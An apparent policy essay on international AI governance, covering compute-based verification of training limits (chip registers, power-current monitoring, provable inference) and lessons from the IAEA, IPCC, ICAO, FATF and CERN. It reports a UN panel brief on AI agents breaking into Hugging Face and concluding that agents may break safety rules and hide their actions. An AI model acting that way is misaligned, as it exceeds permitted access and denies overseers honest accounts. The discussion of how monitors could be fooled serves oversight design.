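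Some critics think the IAEA is a poor model because it has already failed. Belfield disagrees, and says that most assessments rate it very successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring compliance. Those successes do not include stopping a determined government, a weakness that North Korea exposed. An agency that only raises the alarm can still be worth having if others have time to respond. Other countries had more than a decade to respond to North Korea, but an AI developer could train and release a dangerous model within months. Belfield is encouraged by the IAEA's slow start because it shows that a weak agency can gain powers over time, but an AI agency may not have decades to do so.

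Most of these objections are to copying the IAEA and do not rule out an agency designed around AI. The leading states' refusal, however, would defeat any agency that needed to inspect or stop their companies. The IAEA never had to overcome this problem, because the five recognised nuclear powers admit its inspectors only where they choose. If an AI agency copied that arrangement, its inspectors could demand access in Kenya and Brazil but would need an invitation to visit the data centres in the United States and China where companies train most frontier models.

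## What inspectors of AI could check

If the United States and China did invite inspectors into those data centres, the inspectors would need something to measure. An IAEA inspector can weigh a container of uranium, but nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it could help someone attack a power grid. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, concludes that techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything reliable about it to another party. (The Board advises the Secretary-General and is separate from the UN Scientific Panel.) The Board's scientists think compute is one of the most promising places to start instead.

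### Why compute is the closest thing to uranium

The Board gives five reasons. Frontier AI needs a great deal of compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are easy to find because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. A government can keep chips from someone, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Anyone with access can count the chips and calculate how many operations they could perform. Finally, few companies are involved, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

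The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. An inspection agreement between those two would cover roughly nine tenths of that performance.

Chips are harder to inspect than uranium. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so an inspector who finds some in the wrong place has found a problem. The same AI chips can train a dangerous model one week and answer customers' tax questions the next, so inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Each generation of chips also does more work than the last, whereas the amount of uranium in a bomb has changed little in decades.

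### How many chips a training run takes

Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that Belfield uses. Many proposals count in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, which delivers about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. One chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time needs about 29,000 chips. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw about 20 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a power draw that large is hard to hide.

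The H100 came out in 2022, and newer chips are faster. With chips four times as fast, the same run would need about 7,200. The table shows the same calculation for other thresholds in laws and proposals, each for a 100-day run.

| Size of run | Where the figure comes from | Chips like the H100 | Chips four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Belfield's threshold for notifying a government | 29,000 | 7,200 |
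| 10^25 FLOP | The EU's presumption of systemic risk | 2,900 | 720 |
| 10^24 FLOP | The limit in the MIRI draft | 290 | 72 |
| 10^23 FLOP | The EU's guideline for what counts as a general-purpose model | 29 | 7 |

A site for the first row is an industrial plant, while the chips in the last row would fit in a cupboard. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Checking anything much smaller would mean inspecting ordinary companies' computer rooms and eventually people's homes.

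Better algorithms further reduce the number of chips needed. Suppose researchers cut the compute needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which takes about 270 of the faster chips. A treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP would not cover this run. If the limit were lowered to match, inspectors would have to watch every site with a few hundred chips.

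Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back a particular ability forever. They think inspectors should watch the most advanced systems so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If the defences took longer than expected, governments could gain time by restricting chip production or the large experiments that lead to better algorithms, but this would be expensive. A compute limit therefore gives governments extra time, perhaps only a few years, and its value depends on how they use that time.

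### Counting chips and buildings

In the scheme Baker and colleagues propose, companies first declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. Inspectors then try to establish whether the declared work happened as described and complied with the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether any data centres went undeclared. The IAEA largely lacked a check for undeclared sites in Iraq before 1991.

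A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the chance of being caught is roughly that of the weakest check. Suppose inspectors would spot a false declaration nine times out of ten but a hidden data centre only one time in five. In the two-state example, p is then about 0.2, so the penalty for cheating has to exceed 5 points.

An inspection would begin with a register of chips. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique ID, recording every change of owner, and sending auditors to check a random sample. Scher and Thiergart propose much the same in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inspectors would first locate the chips, either by using owners' reports and visiting sites or by monitoring the chip factories. Security cameras would then show whether any chips left. Inspectors could start this work immediately if governments let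 them in.

No international register of AI chips exists yet. Setting one up for new chips should be fairly easy, because so few factories make them. Registering chips that companies have already bought is harder, because the register would be unreliable if the initial count were wrong. The IAEA faced that problem in North Korea, where the dispute concerned plutonium produced before inspectors arrived. Chips could also transmit their location, but this requires hardware that a determined government cannot tamper with, and engineers have not yet shown that they can build it.

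The next step is a list of data centres. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares visits to them with inspections under START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Inspectors would count the chips, look for signs of tampering and review the site's security. Governments may not want to give a rival a list of targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

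Inspectors need other ways to find sites that are missing from the list. Satellite images and electricity supplies can reveal very large ones, and intelligence agencies already have ways to look for them. For smaller sites, inspectors would depend more on people. Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing staff and setting up programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers. Both methods are ready to use, and building and running a secret data centre takes many employees, any of whom might talk. But nobody knows how well these methods would work in a country that severely punishes people for talking.

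Developers would then declare large training runs in advance, as Belfield also proposes. In the system that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, the company that rents out the chips confirms the declaration before providing them, much as banks check a customer's identity. The Board considers such a system technically feasible but does not address the politics. The EU already has part of it, because its AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models that reach 10^25 FLOP.

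Even a simple declaration needs careful wording. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda draws on the history of arms control and calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". AI negotiators would have to decide, for instance, whether further training of a finished model counts towards its declared total. Panda wants specialists to do this technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely.

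### Checking what the chips did

Suppose a developer declares a training run that used 29,000 chips for 100 days. Inspectors could take records the developer saved during training, repeat a random part of the run on computers they trust, and check whether the results match. They could also use power meters to estimate how much computing the whole data centre did, and compare that with the total for all declared jobs.

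Comparing the chips' capacity with the declared jobs resembles the IAEA's accounting for plutonium. If the chips could have performed 10^26 operations and the declared jobs used only 7 × 10^25, inspectors still have 3 × 10^25 to account for. The chips may have sat idle or run inefficiently, or they may have trained an undeclared model using three times the computation set by the EU's threshold. The problem is worse at larger sites, as it is at larger plutonium plants. At a site that performs 10^27 operations a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent leaves 10^25 operations in doubt.

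Inspectors should not treat every gap as a violation. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely or demand more intrusive checks, and only then call for a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. Panda also warns against designing verification around the worst case, because no system can satisfy someone who demands certainty.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested how well the electrical current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on, reveals what kind of work the chip is doing. He used a sensor to record 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, training a model, or running a finished one (called inference). A program learned the current patterns of idling and inference, the permitted uses in this experiment, and raised an alarm when the current didn't match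 them.

The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. When he mixed training with permitted work, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with separate monitors would set off about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine readings before acting on them. The method also relies on a trustworthy recording of permitted work. If that recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss forbidden training without showing any sign of a fault.

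Cryptography offers another kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a particular model and then proves mathematically that this model produced each response. The researchers say such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

Inference is easier to check than training. If a treaty paused all training, inspectors would only need to confirm that the chips were running permitted models. If it allowed training up to a limit, they would have to measure the training itself. Some researchers therefore want to develop checks on inference first. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against putting most of the effort there. With only those checks, inspectors could verify a pause but not a slower pace, which governments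 may find much easier to accept.

Most of these tools are still at the research stage. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed them at a workshop in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by FAR.AI, one of the organisers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagreed widely in 2025 about building checks into chips. Optimists thought this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists thought it was impossible between rival states. Results like Kimpson's make the optimists' view more believable for simple external sensors, but are less relevant to chips that must withstand attack by a government that owns them.

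### Testing models and reporting incidents

After training, inspectors could test the finished model for dangerous abilities. Several governments already have institutes that do this, mostly with the developers' consent. The United States went further in June 2026, when the Trump administration in effect restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. So a government can delay a release even without a settled procedure for doing so.

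An international test needs a partner in each country. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine Chinese bodies with an interest in the subject, from the internet regulator to the army, and finds that none has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. American testers might therefore have no Chinese counterpart with the authority to agree on a method or accept a result.

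Testers also need to know that the model they are testing is the one the company will release. Cryptographic proofs may eventually confirm this. Interpreting the results is harder. If a model fails to help with a biological weapon, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from verification, since inspectors could prove that a model scored below a limit on a test even if the test measures the wrong thing.

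Once people are using a model, inspectors would rely on reports of serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to report some of these incidents to the state. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the approach, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the power to check their claims.

The EU's definition of an incident largely determines what AI developers must report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes a case that a developer would not have had to report because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission has partly closed this gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents. An international duty to report would need wording that covers an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, even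 if it damages nothing.

A company can report only what it notices, and it may prefer to keep quiet. A duty to report would still help inspectors assign blame. If a cloud provider or government quickly reports a violation on its own territory, it probably was not involved. If it says nothing and the violation comes out later, other countries have reason to suspect that it was.

### Copies, abilities and secrets

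Inspectors cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and no inspector could keep track of every copy. An agreement could require tests before a developer publishes a model's weights, while the model still has one owner and few copies. After publication, governments would have to rely on defences, such as fixing the software flaws that the model can find. Supporters of compute limits sometimes point out that using a model on a large scale also takes many chips, but Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model might be dangerous on a small scale too.

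A model's abilities also no longer depend only on the size of its training run, because developers can get more out of a model by giving it tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A rule based on training compute may therefore miss a model that is more dangerous than its size suggests. A register of chips would still help, because the chips that run models are largely the same as those that train them. Governments could also use the compute threshold only to decide which companies to look at, and then examine everything those companies do. This seems the better use of a threshold, but it gives inspectors a much broader job than measuring one training run.

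The objection to inspection that matters most to the two leading states is that it could expose secrets. A developer's weights and methods may be worth billions of dollars, and a rival government could gain more from stealing them than from any agreement. The proposed answer is to let inspectors check a narrow claim without seeing anything else. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published by Amodo, a company that develops verification tools, proposes that the parties agree on the claims in advance and withhold weights, training data and customers' data.

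Confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips, lets inspectors test a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the inspectors supply encrypted test questions, and the chip runs only a program that both sides have examined. The only output is a result such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that the feature probably would not withstand every attack by a state. It suggests that rivals could instead build and guard a neutral data centre together and run the most sensitive checks there.

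Some Chinese experts find this approach attractive. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Chinese and Western researchers, including Shih and Song, co-wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), which cautions that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. These researchers do not speak for their governments, but their interest suggests that China's refusal to open its companies to foreigners need not rule out every form of verification.

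Verification tools could also do harm. Engineers could design chips that run only with permission, and whoever granted it would have power over every company and country that used the chips. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of that power and would limit inspections to large-scale computing.

Koonin is more sceptical. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, he calls verification one of three hard constraints on any attempt to govern how companies develop AI, and warns that approaches that ignore these constraints can be counterproductive. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues instead that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without futuristic technology, by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

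Inspectors with full access to a company's offices, records and staff could learn a great deal today, as financial auditors do. But Chatham House thinks China cannot accept full access, and American companies are unlikely to welcome Chinese auditors either. For now, governments would have to choose between intrusive checks that probably work and checks that protect secrets but still need research.

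### Which promises governments could check today

As of December 2026, the difference between intrusive and discreet checks sorts the possible promises roughly as follows.

| Promise | With full access to the company | Without seeing models, data or code |
|---|---|---|
| To switch off a particular data centre | Yes | Yes |
| To keep declared chips at a declared site | Yes | Yes, with visits and cameras |
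| To test a model before releasing it | Yes, though the test may miss a danger | Partly |
| To keep training at a declared site below a limit | Probably | Not yet |
| To report every serious incident | Partly | Only if outsiders notice or staff speak up |
| To have no undeclared data centres | Only very large ones | Only very large ones |
| To leave the safeguards on downloaded models in place | No | No |

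As the first row shows, the most drastic promise is among the easiest to check. David (in Somerville), a blogger who says he is not an expert, makes this point in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let countries turn the data centres back on for permitted work, so they would give up far less by signing.

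The fourth row could change fairly soon. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It proposes special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre and a shared site where both sides could analyse the results in private. It describes much poorer prospects for verifying rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, which compute far from any data centre and which armies will not want to show to anyone.

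The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly are more confident about limits on development itself. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), they contend that governments can limit frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit. That is plausible for large training runs at known sites, but for now only if both countries accept intrusive access. The MIRI draft would also restrict research on better algorithms, but such limits cannot yet be verified in this way, and the research may leave little trace beyond a few people's notes and some small experiments.

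How much doubt to accept is a political decision. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union would allow three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The two sides gave up on a complete ban and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors on site. Both went on testing underground for more than 25 years. An AI treaty that covered only what satellites and visitors can see would leave a similar gap, and developers would have a strong incentive to move their work where the treaty didn't apply.

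## Other models: climate science, aviation and finance

Most international bodies never ask countries to reveal their secrets. Some collect facts, some check whether national regulators do their jobs, and one has pushed dozens of governments to change their laws by publishing a list of countries that fall short of its standards. These bodies show that governments could do a lot about AI without the intrusive inspections that the United States and China resist, but that much depends on the largest countries taking part.

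### How governments approve climate science

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It assesses existing research but does none of its own, and it publishes a full set of reports every five to seven years.

According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, experts first draft an outline, which member governments approve along with a schedule and a budget. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected leaders choose among the nominees. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review. Experts and governments then review a second draft and a short summary for policymakers. The authors must consider every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies.

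Governments then accept the long chapters of the finished report as a balanced assessment, without going through the wording. The summary for policymakers is the part ministers are likely to read, and governments approve it line by line with the authors in the room.

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws partly on IPCC meetings she observed between 2014 and 2022, describes how governments approve a single sentence. If no delegate objects, the sentence stands. If some do, the authors respond and may offer other wording. When only a few delegates remain unhappy, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. A wider dispute goes to a contact group, co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, which can last for days. If that fails, governments can delete the sentence or record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes. In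 practice, they can't rewrite it against the authors' wishes, because the IPCC would face severe criticism. A session usually takes a week, or two weeks online.

Some of these disputes have little to do with science. In 2014 several governments objected to a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income, and to a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both could affect the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Frustrated authors said the document had become a summary by policymakers instead of for them. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that delegates nearly cut a paragraph on climate justice from another summary in the same round. He said they became more cooperative once the authors threatened to resign.

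In return, governments that have approved a finding are expected not to dispute it later in climate negotiations. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons policymakers trust the IPCC. But governments do not always stand by what they approved. After they approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, the United States put on record that it did not endorse all the findings. At that year's climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

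Governments can also hold up the work through their control of the schedule. They are divided over whether the next three main reports should all appear in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement, or be spread over 2028 and 2029. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four proposed timetables, the fastest ending in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without agreement (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). In December governments agreed the IPCC's budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). The Trump administration had announced in January that the United States would leave the IPCC.

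### Who establishes the facts about AI

Governments have much less control over the UN Scientific Panel. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American delegate called the Panel and the UN's dialogue on AI a "significant overreach". Two members are from the United States and two are from China, but all 40 serve as individuals. Their terms last three years. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

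The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. No government approved the text. The members broadly agreed with it, but none had to endorse every point. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with what AI systems can do. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

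The Panel says the science does not yet support confident conclusions about AI's effect on jobs or about how much AI helps people without state backing make biological weapons. It counted dozens of instruments for governing AI but found little evidence of whether they work. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves, so an outside assessment may be the only one available to them.

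The IPCC's timetable would be far too slow for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, the tasks would become roughly a thousand times longer during a six-year IPCC assessment. The AI Panel reports yearly and can publish short briefs in between. On 21 September it released one, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. The Panel's members concluded that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody intended, and that such agents may break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. Under the IPCC's procedure, American delegates could have contested each of those findings, and the brief might still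 be a draft.

The drawback is that governments can easily ignore findings they never approved. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that too much government involvement damages scientists' credibility, while too little makes their work irrelevant. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the Panel, but richer countries refused. Governments also could not agree on detailed working rules, so the resolution creating the Panel leaves them out. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to decide how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish their decisions.

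The Panel is also not fully independent of companies and donors. Four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, paid for or otherwise supported the preliminary report. None of this shows that anyone influenced the findings, but a government that dislikes them could cite these ties as a reason to reject them.

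The International AI Safety Report is a second source of facts. Britain commissioned it when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. According to the UK government (2025), Britain's AI institute houses the report's secretariat until countries agree on a permanent home. The report covers the risks of general-purpose AI and what might reduce them, while the UN Scientific Panel also deals with farming, education and culture. The two overlap a good deal. Bengio helps to lead both, and the panel cites the report, so their agreement should not count as two independent findings.

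Both groups mostly review other people's work, while national AI institutes can produce new evidence by testing models themselves. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members presented their first guidance on best practice at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities.

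| | Who picks the authors? | What say do governments have over the text? | How long does it take? | Does it test AI models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its elected leaders, mostly from governments' nominees | They approve the summaries line by line | Five to seven years | No |
| UN Scientific Panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | None | Three months for the first report, then yearly | No |
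| International AI Safety Report | Its chair | Advisers whom governments nominate can comment | About a year | No |
| Institutes' network | The institutes | The institutes are mostly government bodies | Varies | Yes, through its members |

China is not part of the network. The United States takes part in it but voted against the members of the UN Scientific Panel, which China supports. So no body that studies frontier AI has the full backing of both countries. The IPCC had that backing for most of its history, and this was the main reason its findings were hard to dispute.

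### How aviation regulators check one another

Regulators need standards as well as facts, and for air travel the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets them. ICAO is a UN agency with 193 member states, created by a convention signed in Chicago in 1944.

Technical experts draft each new safety standard at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and governments and industry comment on it. ICAO's 36-state Council adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote, and it takes effect unless a majority of all member states object. The process takes about two years. A state that cannot comply must notify ICAO of how its rules differ from the standard. This lets ICAO set demanding standards before every member can meet them, and other countries can see which states fall short.

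In the 1990s it became clear that some states had adopted the rules without hiring anyone to enforce them. Since 1999 ICAO has audited its members' aviation regulators. Auditors check whether a country has the necessary laws, enough qualified inspectors, a sound way of licensing pilots and airlines, and a record of fixing the problems its inspectors find. They may visit an airline, but only to see whether the regulator supervises it properly. If they find a serious failure that the country does not correct quickly, ICAO publishes a warning.

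ICAO cannot ground an aeroplane, but its member countries can keep one out, because the Chicago convention obliges them to recognise another country's licences only if that country meets ICAO's minimum standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign regulators, and airlines from a country whose regulator fails cannot add flights to the United States. The European Union can ban every airline that a weak regulator oversees, as it did with Indonesia's airlines in 2007.

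Thailand shows how international audits and national restrictions can work together. In early 2015, ICAO's auditors found that Thailand's regulator had not checked airlines properly before certifying them. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, ICAO published its warning in June, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. The Thai government created a new regulator and made the airlines go through certification again. ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025. The restrictions hurt Thai airlines with good safety records, but gave them a strong reason to press their government for a better regulator.

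The institutes' guidance is the beginning of common standards for AI, but nobody audits AI regulators, and many countries don't have one. Aviation officials can also use evidence from decades of crashes to decide what a safe aircraft needs, while the institutes are still working out how to run a fair test.

A bigger difference is border control. Officials can refuse to let an aircraft land, but an AI service arrives over the internet, and someone who downloads a model passes no checkpoint. Airlines also need common rules to do business abroad, whereas an AI company can serve customers in a hundred countries without any.

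Aviation's system for investigating crashes would be easier to copy. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered can take part. The purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Suppose an AI agent built by a Californian company broke into a hospital's computers in Kenya. A similar rule would let Kenya lead the inquiry and oblige American officials and the company to help. Today Kenya could ask for the company's records but might get no answer.

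### What a bad listing costs

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. It has about 40 members and, with its regional partners, covers more than 200 countries and territories. Under its 40 recommendations, governments should, for example, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

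Officials from other countries carry out the reviews. They read a country's laws, spend about two weeks there interviewing regulators, police and banks, and rate both the laws and the results. The members then debate the ratings and publish them. A country with poor ratings usually has a year to improve before it can be put on the "grey list", which means increased monitoring and an agreed plan of reforms. To get off the list, it has to complete the plan and let reviewers visit to confirm this. For countries on the "black list", the FATF asks other countries to take extra care in financial dealings and, in the most serious cases, to impose countermeasures. In 2025 the black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and only North Korea and Iran faced countermeasures.

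Banks and investors impose most of the penalty by checking customers in a listed country more closely, charging them more or taking their business elsewhere. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Their data covered 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Foreign companies' direct investment fell by 3 per cent of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 per cent, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6 per cent.

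That is a very large penalty for being named on a public list, but the estimate calls for some caution because countries are often already in trouble when they are listed, and investors might have left some of them anyway. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which other influences to account for, which reduces this problem without removing it.

The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to outlaw the financing of terrorism, but better laws do not necessarily reduce crime. The policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that the whole system against money laundering deprives criminals of less than 0.1 per cent of their proceeds. Banks have also cut off charities and money-transfer firms to avoid trouble. A list of countries with weak AI oversight could likewise produce many new laws without making models much safer.

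Nobody publishes such a list for AI. If someone did, cloud providers and chip sellers would have to treat customers from listed countries as suspect, as banks do now, and they would need a reason to do so. Banks take the FATF's lists seriously partly because they depend on access to dollars and fear American regulators. The lists also do little to constrain the most powerful country. A 2016 review gave the United States the lowest possible rating on one standard because it let people hide who owns a company. One failing is not enough for a listing under the FATF's rules, but even if there had been more, it is hard to imagine banks around the world treating American customers as suspect.

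### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) combines these methods in a plan for an International AI Organization. The plan borrows from ICAO, the FATF and the International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping. The new body would agree on minimum standards for civilian frontier AI and certify each country whose laws and regulator met them. Governments would regulate their own companies.

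A developer in California would therefore deal with American officials, who would license it, test its models and act if it broke the rules. The international auditors would examine the American regulator. This arrangement matters to states with leading companies, because no foreign inspector would need to see a model's weights. A poorer country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

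Under Trager and colleagues' plan, members would penalize an uncertified country by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI, and they could also refuse to sell it advanced chips. The import ban would put pressure on a country that has plenty of chips but wants to sell its products abroad, whereas Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies on chips alone.

They also address a familiar weakness of sanctions: each country hopes the others will bear the cost. After some lead time, a country would have to write the import and export bans into its own law to keep its certificate. If Brazil kept buying from an uncertified country, it would risk losing access to members' markets. Enforcement normally requires members to act together, but under this rule they would have to act together to avoid it. In the two-state example, this raises F, the penalty for cheating, without a Security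 Council vote.

Trager and colleagues leave out military AI because they expect progress there to be slower. They would put technical experts, civil society, and states with and without frontier AI on the board. They thought governments could settle the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, which looks very optimistic now. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would have to follow the rules but would also benefit from a single set of them.

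### If the largest producers stayed out

The plan works best against a small country that needs its neighbours' markets. The United States and China have about nine tenths of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, so the plan would work very differently depending on which of them joined.

| Who joins | What members give up by enforcing the bans | Pressure on those outside |
|---|---|---|
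| Both the United States and China | Little | Strong |
| The United States but not China | Cheap and often downloadable Chinese models | Real, though China has a huge home market and makes some of its own chips |
| China but not the United States | Most leading models and chips | Moderate at best, with a high risk of retaliation |
| Neither | Nearly all frontier AI | Weak, because members would suffer first |

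Suppose American developers earn $100 billion a year in member countries, and meeting the standards would cost them $20 billion. A ban would cost them five times as much as complying, but American officials would probably guess that the members would back down, because a ban would hurt the members too. Customers there pay the $100 billion because the AI is worth at least that to them. They would lose any value beyond what they pay, and businesses would have to replace systems they depend on. The US government could also respond with tariffs.

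The requirement to enforce the bans could then discourage countries from joining, which is the opposite of what Trager and colleagues intend. It gives countries a reason to join only if the United States is a member, because those that stay out would lose access to the American market. Without the United States, a country that joins has to promise to cut itself off from American AI, and few governments would sign that. If a small group starts first and expands later, as Trager and colleagues suggest it might, it would have to leave the requirement out until at least one of the two large producers had joined.

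Control over chip supplies would not make the plan work. Taiwan and the Netherlands are unlikely to withhold supplies from an uncertified United States. Their companies control steps in chipmaking that nobody else can perform, but both countries rely on American military protection and American designs. The United States is also organising chip-producing countries and other partners around its own aims. Its Pax Silica alliance had 24 members in June 2026, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026), and the alliance's projects include a logistics platform in Panama and a manufacturing course at Stanford University. Such an alliance could one day make safety standards a condition of access to chips, but only if the United States wanted it to.

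Even with good participation, the import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer can see where a car was assembled but not whether its engineers used an uncertified country's model to write the braking software. The Brazilian firm that adapts a downloaded DeepSeek model would be an even harder case. Its service comes from Brazil, so Brazil's certificate would have to depend on policing which models its companies use. A narrower rule, such as one covering only AI services sold directly to customers, would miss a lot but could at least be enforced.

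A certification scheme without the United States and China could still help smaller countries build competent regulators, and could stop a developer from moving to a member country with lax rules. But it would have little effect on the companies that build most frontier models today.

### A laboratory instead of a regulator

Some people would rather have countries build AI together than police one another, on the model of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in the 1950s and that now has 25 members. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and the founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. CERN succeeded because physicists needed machines that no single European country wanted to pay for, and because nobody expected the results to bring a military or commercial advantage. Frontier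 AI differs on both counts. Companies already own the machines, and CERN's yearly budget of about $1.5 billion is less than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together could spend in a day in 2026. A laboratory that had to publish everything would also give away the weights of any dangerous model it trained. Shared safety research, such as the project Ho and colleagues describe, fits the CERN model much better, since researchers could publish most of it and rivals would benefit from one another's work.

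### One agency or many

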